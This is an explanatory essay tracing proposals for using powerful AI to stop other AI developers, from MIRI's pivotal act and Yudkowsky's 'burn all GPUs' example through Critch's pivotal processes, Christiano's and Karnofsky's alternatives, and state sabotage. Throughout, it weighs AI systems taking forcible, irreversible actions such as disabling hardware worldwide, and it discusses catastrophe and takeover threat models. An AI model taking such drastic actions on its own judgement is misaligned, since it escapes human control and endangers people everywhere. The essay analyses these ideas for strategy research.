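# From pivotal acts to existential security and defensive acceleration: how plans for using AI to stop other AI developers were restated

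## The problem of other developers, and six questions to ask of any plan

Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, have proposed using AI itself as protection. In the best-known version around 2021, whoever first controlled a very powerful AI would use it to take a single decisive action that stopped everyone else from building a dangerous one. Later proposals focused on defensive technology, AI tools for forecasting and negotiation, and giving defenders the strongest models before attackers have them. All these proposals respond to the problem that even if one developer makes its own AI safe, others may not.

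### Why one safe AI is not enough

*Alignment* is the work of getting an AI system to behave as its developers intend, without dangerous aims of its own. Failures of alignment are most worrying in a *superintelligence*. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) defines this as a system that can rapidly learn to do far better than an intelligent person at nearly all intellectual tasks. Researchers call a system that roughly matches people across those tasks artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

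Suppose one company aligns its superintelligence perfectly. Its competitors still have their chips, their engineers and the published research, and the company's work on its own system doesn't make theirs safe. If one of them skips the safety work or gets it wrong, a dangerous system still arrives, a little later. The careful company can't solve the problem by not building superintelligence either, because that would leave the most powerful systems to people who worry less about safety.

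How much later other developers would catch up is partly an empirical matter. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, compares the best closed models, whose makers don't release the files, with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. Since January 2026 the open models have trailed by four months on average on Epoch's index of general capability, a gap similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In cyber capabilities the lag is six to seven months, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch's *Open-weight models*. A report in the same collection describes how the model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which the developers had published but not yet shipped to users, into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. These lags are measured on tests, which don't show where a catastrophic threshold lies or whether there is one. But if a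 careful leader crossed such a threshold today, it could expect a head start of months.

Other developers can be dangerous even if they keep control of their systems. Nielsen points out that a fully obedient superintelligence could do great damage on behalf of Vladimir Putin, or of a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the doomsday cult that in the 1980s and 1990s sought weapons to kill nearly all humans. He thinks the danger depends on how much power a system gives its user or itself. If he is right, the problem would remain even if every developer solved alignment.

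A serious reply is that by the time a careless developer catches up, safe AI of similar strength may already be in wide use. Defenders will have patched their software and will be screening for new pathogens, so the latecomer's system may be able to do little damage. Whether this is enough depends on how attack compares with defence. Nielsen uses "recipe for ruin" to mean a cheap, simple procedure by which a small group could do catastrophic damage to humanity. Many such recipes depend on circumstances. For example, a pathogen that would devastate one population would not harm an immune one. But some might be "dominant", or extremely hard to defend against whatever anyone has prepared, and then the only protection is to keep people from developing them. Nielsen thinks easily made self-replicating nanobots are a plausible example, but a cheap recipe for a black hole is not. He does not prove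 that dominant recipes exist, and he traces much of the disagreement to intuitions that people pick up in their training, with physicists and chemists expecting more hidden potential in matter than economists do. The question matters because protective technology may be enough if defence can keep up with attack, but otherwise somebody has to stop the other developers.

### Three terms

The *acute risk period* is the time during which some developer could cause a global catastrophe with AI and nothing reliably prevents it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, used the phrase in the strategic background to a fundraising appeal (MIRI 2017). MIRI reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. To work out what such a future looks like, people need a stable period in which to improve their judgement. They cannot have one while a catastrophe may be a few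 years off, and irreversible decisions made under that pressure are likely to be terrible. MIRI therefore concluded that the acute risk has to end before people try to settle what the long-run future should be.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the whole world. The term goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the size of the lead needed depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A developer that meant to stop all its rivals by force would need something close to a decisive strategic advantage. An AI could cause a catastrophe with much less, since it could wreck civilisation and be destroyed in the process without ever dominating the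 world.

*Differential technological development* is older than either. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, proposed slowing the arrival of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom thought that probably nobody can prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be tolerable for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal to humanity if the banned technology is nanobots that copy themselves in the wild. People can still influence the rate at which technologies arrive, and perhaps the order. In biotechnology this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

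In his 2002 paper, Bostrom counted advances that help attack and defence equally as neutral, unless they came from countries "we identify as responsible", in which case he welcomed them. His scheme thus included a judgement about who should be ahead. He also listed superintelligence among the technologies to hasten. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could shorten the dangerous interval between the first destructive nanobots and an adequate defence.

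### The proposals in order

- December 2017: MIRI describes the likeliest route it can see to a good outcome, in which a careful project uses a deliberately limited, aligned AGI for a few engineering tasks that end the acute risk period. A follow-up, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, explains that the list was a guess about how success would come about, and that MIRI was not itself trying to develop AGI.
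- November 2021: Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, debates alignment with the researcher Richard Ngo. Their exchange is the oldest post in *Pivotal Acts*, a collection on the forum LessWrong about single actions that remove the danger of others building a catastrophic AI.
- 2022: Critics of the pivotal act put forward the *pivotal process*, the same kind of large change brought about by many institutions in separate steps.
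- November 2023: Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes *defensive acceleration*, a form of differential development that favours decentralised and democratic defences.
- March 2025: Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) sets out a case for hastening AI applications that help people foresee dangers, reach agreements and solve specific safety problems. Existential security is the philosopher Toby Ord's term for a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low.
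- March 2025: Joe Carlsmith proposes *AI for AI safety*, the use of AI labour to make AI development itself safer.
- March 2025: Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, under which states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage.
- April 2026: The AI company Anthropic begins Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a powerful new model so that they can secure their software.

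The older vocabulary remained in use alongside the newer one. The LessWrong collection runs to August 2025, when one contributor urged readers to think about the pivotal act again and offered a revised version.

### Six questions

The wording of two proposals does not reliably show whether they require the same things of the world. Six questions help to compare what each one requires.

1. Who acts? It may be one company, one state, a coalition, or thousands of organisations that never meet.
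2. What must the AI be able to do? Disabling every rival project takes a far more capable system than checking facts does. MIRI expected each added capability to make alignment harder, and for that reason it wanted a system with only the abilities needed to end the acute risk period.
3. What does the plan do to other developers? It might destroy their hardware, bind them by an agreement, protect the public from their products, or leave them alone.
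4. Do they consent? Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, argue that slowing technology down is inherently somewhat adversarial, while nearly everyone will welcome faster progress on a beneficial application. Those who want to build one can simply go ahead.
5. Does the plan still work if one developer stays out? Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt observe that once anyone makes a breakthrough, the breakthrough exists, and that if some developers hold back, others may fill the gap. This makes acceleration easy to start. It is also exactly what makes the last unwilling developer so hard to deal with.
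6. What counts as success? One author may mean a definite end to the acute risk period, another a somewhat better chance of getting through it.

Nuclear material makes a simple test case. When Bostrom wrote in 2002, the world's supply of plutonium was about two thousand tons, roughly ten times the amount in warheads. If a dozen states kept such material in stores of uneven quality, a government that feared a bomb made from somebody else's stock could send soldiers to seize the material. It could also negotiate a treaty under which every holder declares its stock and admits inspectors, or pay engineers to design better locks and offer them to anyone who wants them. In this case, the second question is about "the tool" rather than "the AI".

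| Question | Seizure | Treaty | Better locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | One state or a small coalition | The holders and their inspectors | Engineers and the operators of each store |
| What must the tool be able to do? | Find and take every store before its owner can hide it | Reveal cheating in time to respond | Resist thieves |
| What does the plan do to other holders? | Takes their material | Limits and inspects them | Offers them equipment |
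| Do they consent? | No | Those that sign do | Those that install the locks do |
| Does it work if one stays out? | Yes, if soldiers can reach the store | Not for that holder's stock | Not at that site, where thieves will go next |
| What counts as success? | Nobody else has the material | Every stock is known and within limits | No thief obtains any |

Seizure is the only one of the three that works on a holder who refuses to cooperate, but it leaves the least room for error. If soldiers miss one store, they have started a war and still left the enemy with enough plutonium for a bomb. The treaty could fail because, as Bostrom notes of such agreements, strategic bargaining can make it infeasible to buy off every irresponsible party, even when all of them would be better off joining. Locks need the least agreement, but they only keep out thieves and can't stop an owner who decides to build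 a bomb.

A government can also combine the three, as Bostrom does for a harder case. In this case, a laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that constructs objects atom by atom. Other laboratories will soon have one too, and destructive nanobots are much easier to make than defences against them. Bostrom would have states agree on temporary limits and thorough monitoring, put pressure on any that refuse, and use force if persuasion fails. The limits would last until reliable defences were in place. Bostrom asks that an attack go no further than it must, and suggests that compensation to the people of the offending country may be appropriate. The plan is troubling because the attacker has to act before anyone has seen the danger demonstrated, since the demonstration might itself wipe out humanity, and a government that has misjudged the danger can use the same reasoning.

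AI falls somewhere between the two cases. As Bostrom notes, making nuclear weapons requires rare isotopes or large, identifiable plants, which inspectors and soldiers can look for. Training a leading AI model takes large data centres, which are also hard to hide. But anyone who obtains the finished model's files can copy them.

The six answers can also be used to test whether a restatement changes a plan's substance or only its vocabulary. The substance has changed if at least one answer has. A government that renames its seizure "protective custody" has changed only the vocabulary. If it keeps the word "seizure" but sends soldiers only after a vote of all the states at risk, it has changed who acts, which is a change of substance. The test does not measure how large a change is or show why someone made it. An author may choose gentler words for the sake of reputation and also alter the plan.

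A plan is harder to score when its proponents stop mentioning part of it. Suppose the government stops mentioning soldiers and talks only about locks. If it has accepted that some sites will refuse the locks and stay unprotected, its answers have changed. If it still expects to send soldiers to those sites, it has only added locks to the old plan.

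## The pivotal act: one AI stops everyone else

A pivotal act would use one AI to stop all other AI developers, and is the AI counterpart of seizing the plutonium. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI worked out this plan in the most detail.

### The definition and its guard

The *Pivotal act* entry on Arbital, an online reference work for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on alignment, defines the term as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". To qualify, an act must settle the outcome in humanity's favour or drastically raise the chance of a good one. By this standard, curing cancer doesn't qualify, because it wouldn't change the danger from AI, and neither does making a billion dollars on the stock market.

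Yudkowsky called "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning he deliberately defined it narrowly because people have a motive to stretch it. For example, a researcher seeking an AI safety grant might want to write about robotic vehicles putting lorry drivers out of work, because they know they can finish that paper. They could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Each step may be true, but the paper would still be only one of very many small influences on how well countries get on.

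The entry contrasts this with an AI that copies fifty human researchers into a computer and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. Each of them would do more than a year of thinking every hour. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would think much faster than their rivals. This act counts as pivotal even though it doesn't stop other developers, so the definition is wider than the common use of the term, which means stopping them.

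Arbital also compares AI development to dealing from a deck with a few aces in it. Red aces are good superintelligences, black aces are fatal ones, and dealing continues until an ace appears. A card that changes the aces left in the deck from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. One that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is "highly desirable" but not pivotal. This cut-off excludes small contributions even if a few dozen of them would add up to a large one. The entry concedes that the category would be unnecessary if people could reliably quantify what each project adds.

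One item on the entry's list of non-pivotal events has since happened. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Rival developers still had their chips and did not change their plans, so the entry had classified the event correctly.

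Until November 2021, "pivotal" covered disasters as well. An AI taking over the universe was a pivotal event, and so was an act that prevented this. People who asked how hard pivotal acts were could get very different answers, since destroying the world looks much easier than saving it. With Yudkowsky's agreement, an editor then rewrote the entry so that the term meant only good acts. Bad ones became "existential catastrophes", and "astronomically significant events" covered both. The change made discussion clearer, but the term now also implies approval. Under the new definition, a developer that tries to stop its rivals and wrecks the world instead has not performed a pivotal act, so nobody can know beforehand whether a plan qualifies as one.

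### The plan of 2017

In its 2017 fundraising appeal, MIRI broke the route to a good future into eight steps. In the order in which the events would happen, they are:

1. Leading researchers steer towards kinds of AI that people can understand and align. MIRI expected that aligning most other kinds after the fact would take years.
2. A careful project gets far enough ahead to spend a substantial amount of time on safety. Its developers can explain what each part of their system is working on.
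3. The project builds a "minimal aligned AGI", which has only the capabilities that the task requires.
4. The AGI carries out a small set of concrete scientific and engineering tasks.
5. This work produces a technology that can reduce the risk from everyone else's AI.
6. The technology ends the acute risk period.
7. A stable period follows, in which people improve their judgement and solve the rest of the alignment problem.
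8. Humanity works out what long-run future it wants and brings it about.

*Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* responds to readers who took "minimal aligned" to mean "minimally aligned" and thought MIRI was recommending a weak system with little safety work. It says that developers should over-engineer the system for safety as well as limit its capabilities, and that a good plan should work, or fail safely, even if the system turns out much smarter than they intended. It is better for the system never to look for solutions its developers don't want than to look and fail for lack of hardware.

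MIRI wanted the project to have tight security, secrecy about research results, a commitment to the common good and "trustworthy command". Trustworthy command meant that everyone in the chain of command understood the danger, and that non-technical managers would not object if the technical leaders had to delete the code or abandon the project. The project could be anything from a small start-up to a multinational collaboration. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met these conditions.

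MIRI did not name the technology in the fifth step or explain what it would do to other developers. When a reader asked for the details the appeal had promised, MIRI replied that some topics were "reasonably sensitive" and that it had often failed to word its thoughts in a way it felt comfortable publishing. "Sensitive" may have meant dangerous to publish as well as bad for MIRI's reputation. Either way, MIRI was having trouble wording the plan before its critics raised the issue in 2022.

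### Why a weak AI would not be enough

Yudkowsky was blunter in 2021. In the September conversation that Ngo and Yudkowsky published that November, he guessed that in the best case there would be three months to two years in which only a few actors had AGI. Somebody would have to use that time to "flip the gameboard". MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone, contains the argument in full:

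1. Declining to build AGI only postpones the danger. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker actors become able to build it. Yudkowsky's figure is five more actors within two years of the first. If the powerful actors all hold back, the deadline moves, but it does not go away unless progress in both hardware and software halts across the whole world.
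2. A weak AI stops nobody. A sponge is perfectly safe too, but owning one doesn't prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.
3. People cannot stop the other developers unaided, because those developers will resist and are about as capable as anyone who tries to stop them. If such an act were within human reach, somebody could go and do it now.
4. The act therefore needs an AI that can do things its makers could not have worked out. Such a system could kill everyone, and only its design keeps it from doing so. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear core, which melts down if its operators fail to maintain the properties that keep it stable.
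5. The developers cannot practise. Other people would notice a failed attempt, and a bad enough failure would leave nobody to make another.

He concludes that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning that no AI is both too weak to be dangerous and strong enough to stop every other developer. He thinks that using AI to improve public debate would be "cool", but that even this would not stop anyone.

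Yudkowsky's usual example of an act that would be strong enough was to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors on which developers train AI. He was not proposing this, because finding and disabling chips all over the world would mean operating in a complicated open environment, and he thought aligning an AI for that would be needlessly difficult. He used the example as a "mild overestimate" of the power required, and as a test anyone could apply to an alignment method by asking whether it would work on a system able to shut down all the world's GPUs. Many methods fail, either because they produce a system that is too weak or because they would not work on a stronger one.

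Yudkowsky also saw a political problem with pivotal acts. He thought every act powerful enough to work was outside the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose without being dismissed as extremists. In the conversation with Ngo, he explained that he had a different act in mind, which was easier to align but just as unacceptable. He talked about GPUs instead so that he could tell anyone who was outraged that he didn't actually plan to do it. Concern for reputation thus affected the wording of even the bluntest version of the plan. He was candid about the substitution, but readers can't judge the act he preferred because they don't know whom it would harm or how much force it would take.

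Yudkowsky's argument is hard to fault if the act is to be done by force, because a system that can disable hardware on every continent against its owners' wishes could do a great deal of other damage. The argument is weaker against acts that do not use force. There he relies on the observations that nobody he knows has named a weak act that would work and that there is no particular reason why one should exist. The failure to find one is some evidence, but the search took place mostly within a small research community.

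Ngo suggested having an AI make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, which he considered more dangerous than engineering. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He expects AI to speed up alignment research considerably before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. If he is right, fairly weak systems are far more useful than Yudkowsky's argument implies. But a developer that ignores safety research will also ignore what faster research produces, so speeding up that research doesn't by itself provide a way to stop such a developer.

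Mathematics was another candidate. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view of intelligence ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. It did not, and Yudkowsky said that if an AI that only proved theorems could somehow perform a pivotal act, building one would immediately become the obvious line of research. AI has since made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. The more important requirement is still unmet, because nobody has found a theorem whose proof would stop a rival developer.

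*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives a longer list of uses for AI systems that predict the world without pursuing goals. A developer could use one to advance safety research, to get early warning that alignment is failing, or to find the arguments most likely to persuade others to slow down or join forces. The paper calls these possible pivotal acts, but by its definition an act need only reduce the risk substantially. Most of them would count as 51% cards in Arbital's deck. Persuasion could do more if it convinced every developer that mattered, and Yudkowsky would then be wrong about weak acts. The paper does not show that a predictive model could do this, and it warns that people should verify a claim before using AI to spread it.

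Government action is the other proposed alternative to a pivotal act. Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated a later conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, said one crux was whether politics or unthreatening AI could end the acute risk period on their own. Ngo saw promise in controlling computing power, and cited an estimate that better software had cut the computation needed for a fixed AI task 44-fold in seven years. Yudkowsky accepted that the great powers could keep AGI locked up through seven years of such progress if they controlled all the training chips and if AGI resembled nuclear weapons. He doubted that it did, because a bomb's effects are roughly known and its owner doesn't earn more money by making it more powerful. He thought AGI's owner would be tempted to keep increasing its power without knowing what level would be lethal. Yudkowsky also worried that a new method might eventually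 make it necessary to control individual chips.

### Why the plan needed to stop everyone

A made-up example shows why Yudkowsky thought stopping most developers was not enough. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Over twenty years it is about 98%.

If somebody stops nine of the ten developers, the yearly risk falls sharply, to 2%. But over twenty years the remaining developer still has a 1 − 0.98²⁰ chance of causing a catastrophe, or about 33%. To bring the twenty-year risk below 5%, that developer's yearly risk would have to fall to about 0.25%.

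A pivotal act has to keep new projects from starting as well as stop the existing ones. If one more developer with the same 2% risk appears each year after the nine have stopped, there will be twenty of them by the twentieth year, and the total risk over the period will again be about 98%. An attack that only destroyed the world's chip factories would probably not be pivotal, because their owners would rebuild them.

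The result depends heavily on how long the danger lasts. If defences good enough to contain the last developer were ready after three years, the risk until then would be only about 6%. Stopping nine out of ten developers would then look like a great success, but Yudkowsky expected no such defences.

Whether a pivotal act is worth the risk also depends on how dangerous the developers are. In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky writes that he would accept an AGI that performed a pivotal task with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing over a billion people. If ten developers each had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the total risk over twenty years would be about 98%. Even a gamble with a fifty per cent chance of catastrophe would be better than that, provided that success removed the danger for good. But if each developer's yearly risk were 0.1%, the total would be about 18%, and the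 same gamble would be far worse than leaving everyone alone. Nobody has measured the true risk, and a developer that overestimates it could cause a catastrophe by trying to prevent one.

### After the act

The group that carried out the act was supposed to remove the immediate danger and then hand the larger questions to some wider process in which people could change their minds, rather than go on to govern the world. Proponents of the plan agreed with critics that a small group should not decide how the future goes. They said that a modern society fixing its values for ever would be like the Romans doing so two thousand years ago.

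The proponents did not settle what this process would be. They thought there would be time to design it, and that people competent enough to align the first AGI would probably also be wise enough to give up control. That second belief is a guess about character, and a group able to stop every developer on earth could also refuse to hand over anything, with no outside body strong enough to make it. MIRI required a commitment to the common good, but this addresses the problem only if the right people are in charge. Andrew Critch, a critic of the plan, warned in 2022 that a team formed to forcibly shut down all other projects would probably have a hard time.

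Even a group that sincerely meant to wait might not manage to. In *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, Cederborg (2024) assumes that a limited AI works as intended and permanently removes the threat from all outside projects. The people in charge of it can then take as long as they like to decide whether to launch a second AI, a "Sovereign" that would reorganise the world according to a goal they choose. Cederborg argues that they may still hurry because they worry about one another.

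In the main scenario, the people in charge have been enhancing their own intelligence one generation at a time. The newest generation discovers that the latest enhancement has changed its values. If the others find out, they can vote to exclude that generation from all further decisions. It therefore has a reason to push for an immediate launch using a popular proposal that nobody has fully checked. As the most capable group, it may also be good at persuading the others.

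In a second scenario, which needs no enhanced humans, an ordinary electorate controls the limited AI, and launching the Sovereign takes a two-thirds majority. One side has the votes today, but its share shrinks every year through normal political change. It can either risk launching the Sovereign now with an untested goal or lose the chance. This scenario is more convincing because governments often rush legislation through before they lose a majority.

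Haste is risky here because serious flaws in such goals can be hard to see. Cederborg gives the example of a published proposal for an AI that would act on what humanity would want after reflection. The proposal would give extra influence to people who want to hurt others, and this flaw went unnoticed for years. Cederborg concludes that people should start checking such goals now rather than wait for the quiet period that the act is supposed to provide.

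The first reply in the comments disputed the term, objecting that an act which does not buy ample time is not a pivotal act. Another reader pointed out that Arbital's definition has no such requirement, since the fifty fast researchers count as pivotal because they improve the odds. Cederborg changed the title, which had originally used the term. None of this answers the original objection. If a pivotal act must buy ample time, stopping all competitors may not qualify, and if it need not, a pivotal act may not give anyone time to think. The limited AI could perhaps be built not to launch anything for fifty years, whatever its owners voted for. But then its designers would have made a decision binding on everyone while they were still racing their rivals, which MIRI had hoped to avoid.

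### The six questions

| Question | The pivotal act |
|---|---|
| Who acts? | One project with a lead in AGI, or a few at most |
| What must the AI be able to do? | Carry out engineering beyond human ability, at a level where a failure of alignment could kill everyone |
| What does the plan do to other developers? | In the usual version, prevents them all from building dangerous AI, by force if necessary |
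| Do they consent? | No |
| Does it work if one stays out? | Yes, because it doesn't rely on anyone's cooperation, but it fails if the AI misses one |
| What counts as success? | The acute risk period ends, and people have time to decide what comes next |

These answers describe the version in which the AI stops the other developers. If it speeds up fifty researchers instead, the third answer changes because nobody interferes with the other projects. The fifth also changes, because the researchers still have to find a way to deal with any developer that won't use their results. MIRI has since changed its answer to the first question. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it expected to put policy and communications ahead of research and hoped for an agreement among the major governments, like the one that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial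 Superintelligence* (2025) proposes.

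## The case against a single act, 2022 to 2023

Most critics of the pivotal act shared MIRI's fear of other developers. They disagreed about who should stop those developers, and some doubted that stopping them required a single act. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch opened the argument in April 2022 by considering the years in which a laboratory intends to carry out a pivotal act but can't yet.

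### What the intention does to a laboratory

Critch wrote *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) after hearing dozens of people argue, at least a dozen of them seriously, that the first group with a safe AGI should use it to shut down all other projects by force. He shared their fear of what those projects might build, but he said the world lets them continue, so one company need not be responsible for stopping them.

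He counted any violation of private property or the norms of public communication as force, even if it hurt nobody. His examples were hacking competitors to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to wreck AI hardware, flooding the media with AI-generated campaigns against rival companies, and threatening to do such things.

A laboratory with this plan has to hire people who can tolerate an adversarial stance towards the rest of the world. Critch predicted that they would collaborate badly with other institutions, and would come to distrust one another as the team grew and new staff questioned the plan. If they ever controlled a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. Critch also imagined a chief executive wondering whether such people might sneak out with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the company.

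Critch expected rivals to react long before the laboratory acted. Staff change jobs and talk, so other companies would learn that the laboratory was willing to violate their property. They would fear for their own safety as well as their hardware, and would take more risks to get to AGI first.

These are predictions about organisations, and Critch had no leading company to study, since by his account DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not hold this philosophy. Rivals also race for money and prestige, so it is hard to say how much fear of a pivotal act would add. One reader argued that the intention hardly matters, because a laboratory with an aligned AGI would ask it what to do, and the AGI could talk the laboratory out of a bad plan. That reply assumes the laboratory has already succeeded, but its rivals have to decide how fast to go years earlier, when they can see only what it intends.

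Critch's alternative was to persuade outsiders. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities on the way to AGI, and it can show them to influential people who had thought them impossible. Those people could then help regulate the technology. A sceptical reader asked what good it does to call something the UN's job if nobody can get the UN to care. Another reader objected to Critch's use of "legitimate" to describe global regulation, because they thought the word blurred several different complaints into one. Critch agreed and wrote instead of regulation by "a broader base of consensual actors", which is clearer about what he wanted.

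### The AI immune system

In June 2022 Critch published a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, which explained that he objected to getting a large change of course for humanity entirely from one person, institution or AI system, not to the change itself. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the entire internet, including satellites and household devices, would become far more secure. It would also gain a network of emitters that could disable electronics with a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse wherever equipment appeared to be running rogue AI agents. He asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that this would be enough to make humanity safe.

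A single company would be carrying out a pivotal act if it built the system, had its AGI rewrite the world's software, and placed emitters in countries that never asked for them. Any army would treat the emitters as weapons.

In what Critch called a pivotal process, software companies would secure their own products, a few manufacturers would design the emitters, and each state would install them on its own territory under its own laws. The finished hardware could be identical to that of a single act. But the world would change piece by piece, nobody would have to wonder whether one company was about to transform everything, and no laboratory would need staff willing to break into other countries' data centres. Critch thought this route was safer and more practical, but he did not predict that humanity would manage it, because it requires solving a great many coordination problems.

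### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky, whose *AGI Ruin* had just argued that no safe AI is strong enough to stop every developer, responded in the comments by asking what "way more secure" meant. He asked whether superhuman AGIs would have to rewrite the world's systems so that nobody could hack them, even through hardware flaws. He also asked how the global dictatorship running the emitters would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence it would use on countries that refused monitoring. Would AI drones kill political leaders who opposed the plan, so as to spare civilians? He also wanted to know who would control the drones and whether the dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens.

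He said he had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank that such things are scary. Citing George Orwell's essay "Politics and the English Language", he argued that a proposal easily sounds milder when it is vague. He said nobody could judge whether Critch's proposal was less scary until Critch made it more specific.

In April, Critch openly accepted the use of force when he wrote that humanity should develop hardware-destroying pulses for emergencies, including "an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely". He rejected AI companies planning to build the weapons themselves. His June post describes the pulse emitters without mentioning a country that resists them, so people who read only that post could miss that he accepted force. Together, the two posts propose giving the weapons to someone other than AI companies, and they do not promise a world without force.

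The emitters need not lead to a global dictatorship either, since each state could run its own, much as it runs its own police. But if one state refuses to take part and the emitters stop at its border, a rogue AI can run on the other side. If they don't stop there, the participating states have to attack a country that never agreed to the system. A commenter who works on hardware and software systems asked what an American installation would do about a rogue AI in China or Russia. He suspected the "emitters" would in practice be missiles.

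Neither post explains the monitoring, and here Yudkowsky's objection is strongest. The same commenter showed that some machines can be very hard to hack even without superhuman help, if they run fixed code, accept only a few kinds of message and duplicate their hardware. A machine that looks for rogue AI can't be so restricted, since it has to read whatever the suspect sends. Another commenter set out four ways it could turn out:

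- The detector is imprecise and quick to fire, so it shuts down everybody's computers.
- It is imprecise and slow to fire, so rogue AI slips past.
- It is precise and never updated, which means its designers got a very hard problem right for good.
- It is precise because its designers keep updating it, and a rogue AI can attack the updates.

None of this undermines Critch's argument about intentions, because a laboratory that plans to destroy its rivals' hardware frightens them whether or not anyone can build an immune system. But his further claim, that the distributed approach is safer and more practical, depends on details he asked readers to set aside.

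Rob Bensinger of MIRI welcomed pivotal processes as an additional option but objected to shunning pivotal acts. He feared that plans with many steps and actors would obscure which part actually saves the world, and that committees would delay a careful project until a careless one overtook it. He also noted that "safer" can mean either causing less harm oneself or reducing harm overall. When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the harm that bad tests could do, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a laboratory that renounces pivotal acts may avoid causing a disaster itself but leave everyone exposed to one caused by someone else.

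One critic replied that the concept narrows people's thinking because it leaves out small shifts that together change the course of events. He put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at 2–5%. Bensinger gave the same odds that, if anything saved the future, it would be a pivotal process. He suggested that both camps publicly defend the right to discuss both ideas.

### Whether any act has to be pivotal

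Critch kept the large change and divided the work. Christiano, whose response to Yudkowsky also came out in June 2022, doubted that the risk had to end through any one large change. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he names three ways in which aligned AI can shorten the dangerous period:

- It can advance alignment research.
- It can demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is. A good demonstration might move a government as well as a rival company, and a government can compel developers who remain unconvinced.
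- It can consume the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. If aligned systems already do the profitable work and have made the easy technological gains, a newcomer finds less to live on.

Only the third does not depend on the reckless developer's cooperation, since that developer can ignore both the research and the warning. It is also the hardest to assess. Aligned systems might occupy most of the economy and still leave enough of it free for a rogue AI to do terrible damage, particularly if attacking takes far fewer resources than defending. Carlsmith developed Christiano's point further in 2025.

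Christiano also thought the pivotal act was politically unrealistic. An AI laboratory with enough hard power to restrict everyone's computers could use the same power to dictate a new world order. Existing states would correctly see this as a threat to their existence, and he thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how strongly they would respond. He argued that preferring this route to ordinary policy influence would require extreme confidence about how governments work, and that Yudkowsky had no basis for such confidence. Christiano agreed that stopping the development of powerful AI would take geopolitical coordination of a kind that has often failed when the stakes were clearer. But he still thought its chance of success was higher than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of humanity's chance of survival.

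In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, also said that pivotal acts were not his preferred framing for how to deal with dangerous developers, though he acknowledged that people often used it. He preferred a "playbook" to a plan, because a plan suggests that the world fails unless several unlikely things go right, whereas each play in a playbook may improve the odds even if people neglect the others. His four plays were alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and better information security.

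The standards were to grow in stages. Somebody would write a rough voluntary rule, for instance that a company must have strong assurances of security and alignment before deploying an AI able to copy itself and survive on its own. Several leading companies would sign up. Companies that refused would get a worse reputation and have more trouble hiring. When governments decided to regulate, they would copy the rule and recruit the people who wrote and audited it.

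If this went very well, the United States or other governments would enforce the standards abroad without a treaty. Karnofsky's methods ranged from threatened sanctions to "cyberwarfare or even more drastic measures". Cyber sabotage had been the first item on Critch's list of forcible acts. A state that sabotages a foreign AI project does much the same thing to it as a laboratory carrying out a pivotal act would. The state differs in having courts, voters and an army, and in acting after years of public rule-making. But the foreign developer hasn't consented in either case, and the softer vocabulary makes this easy to overlook.

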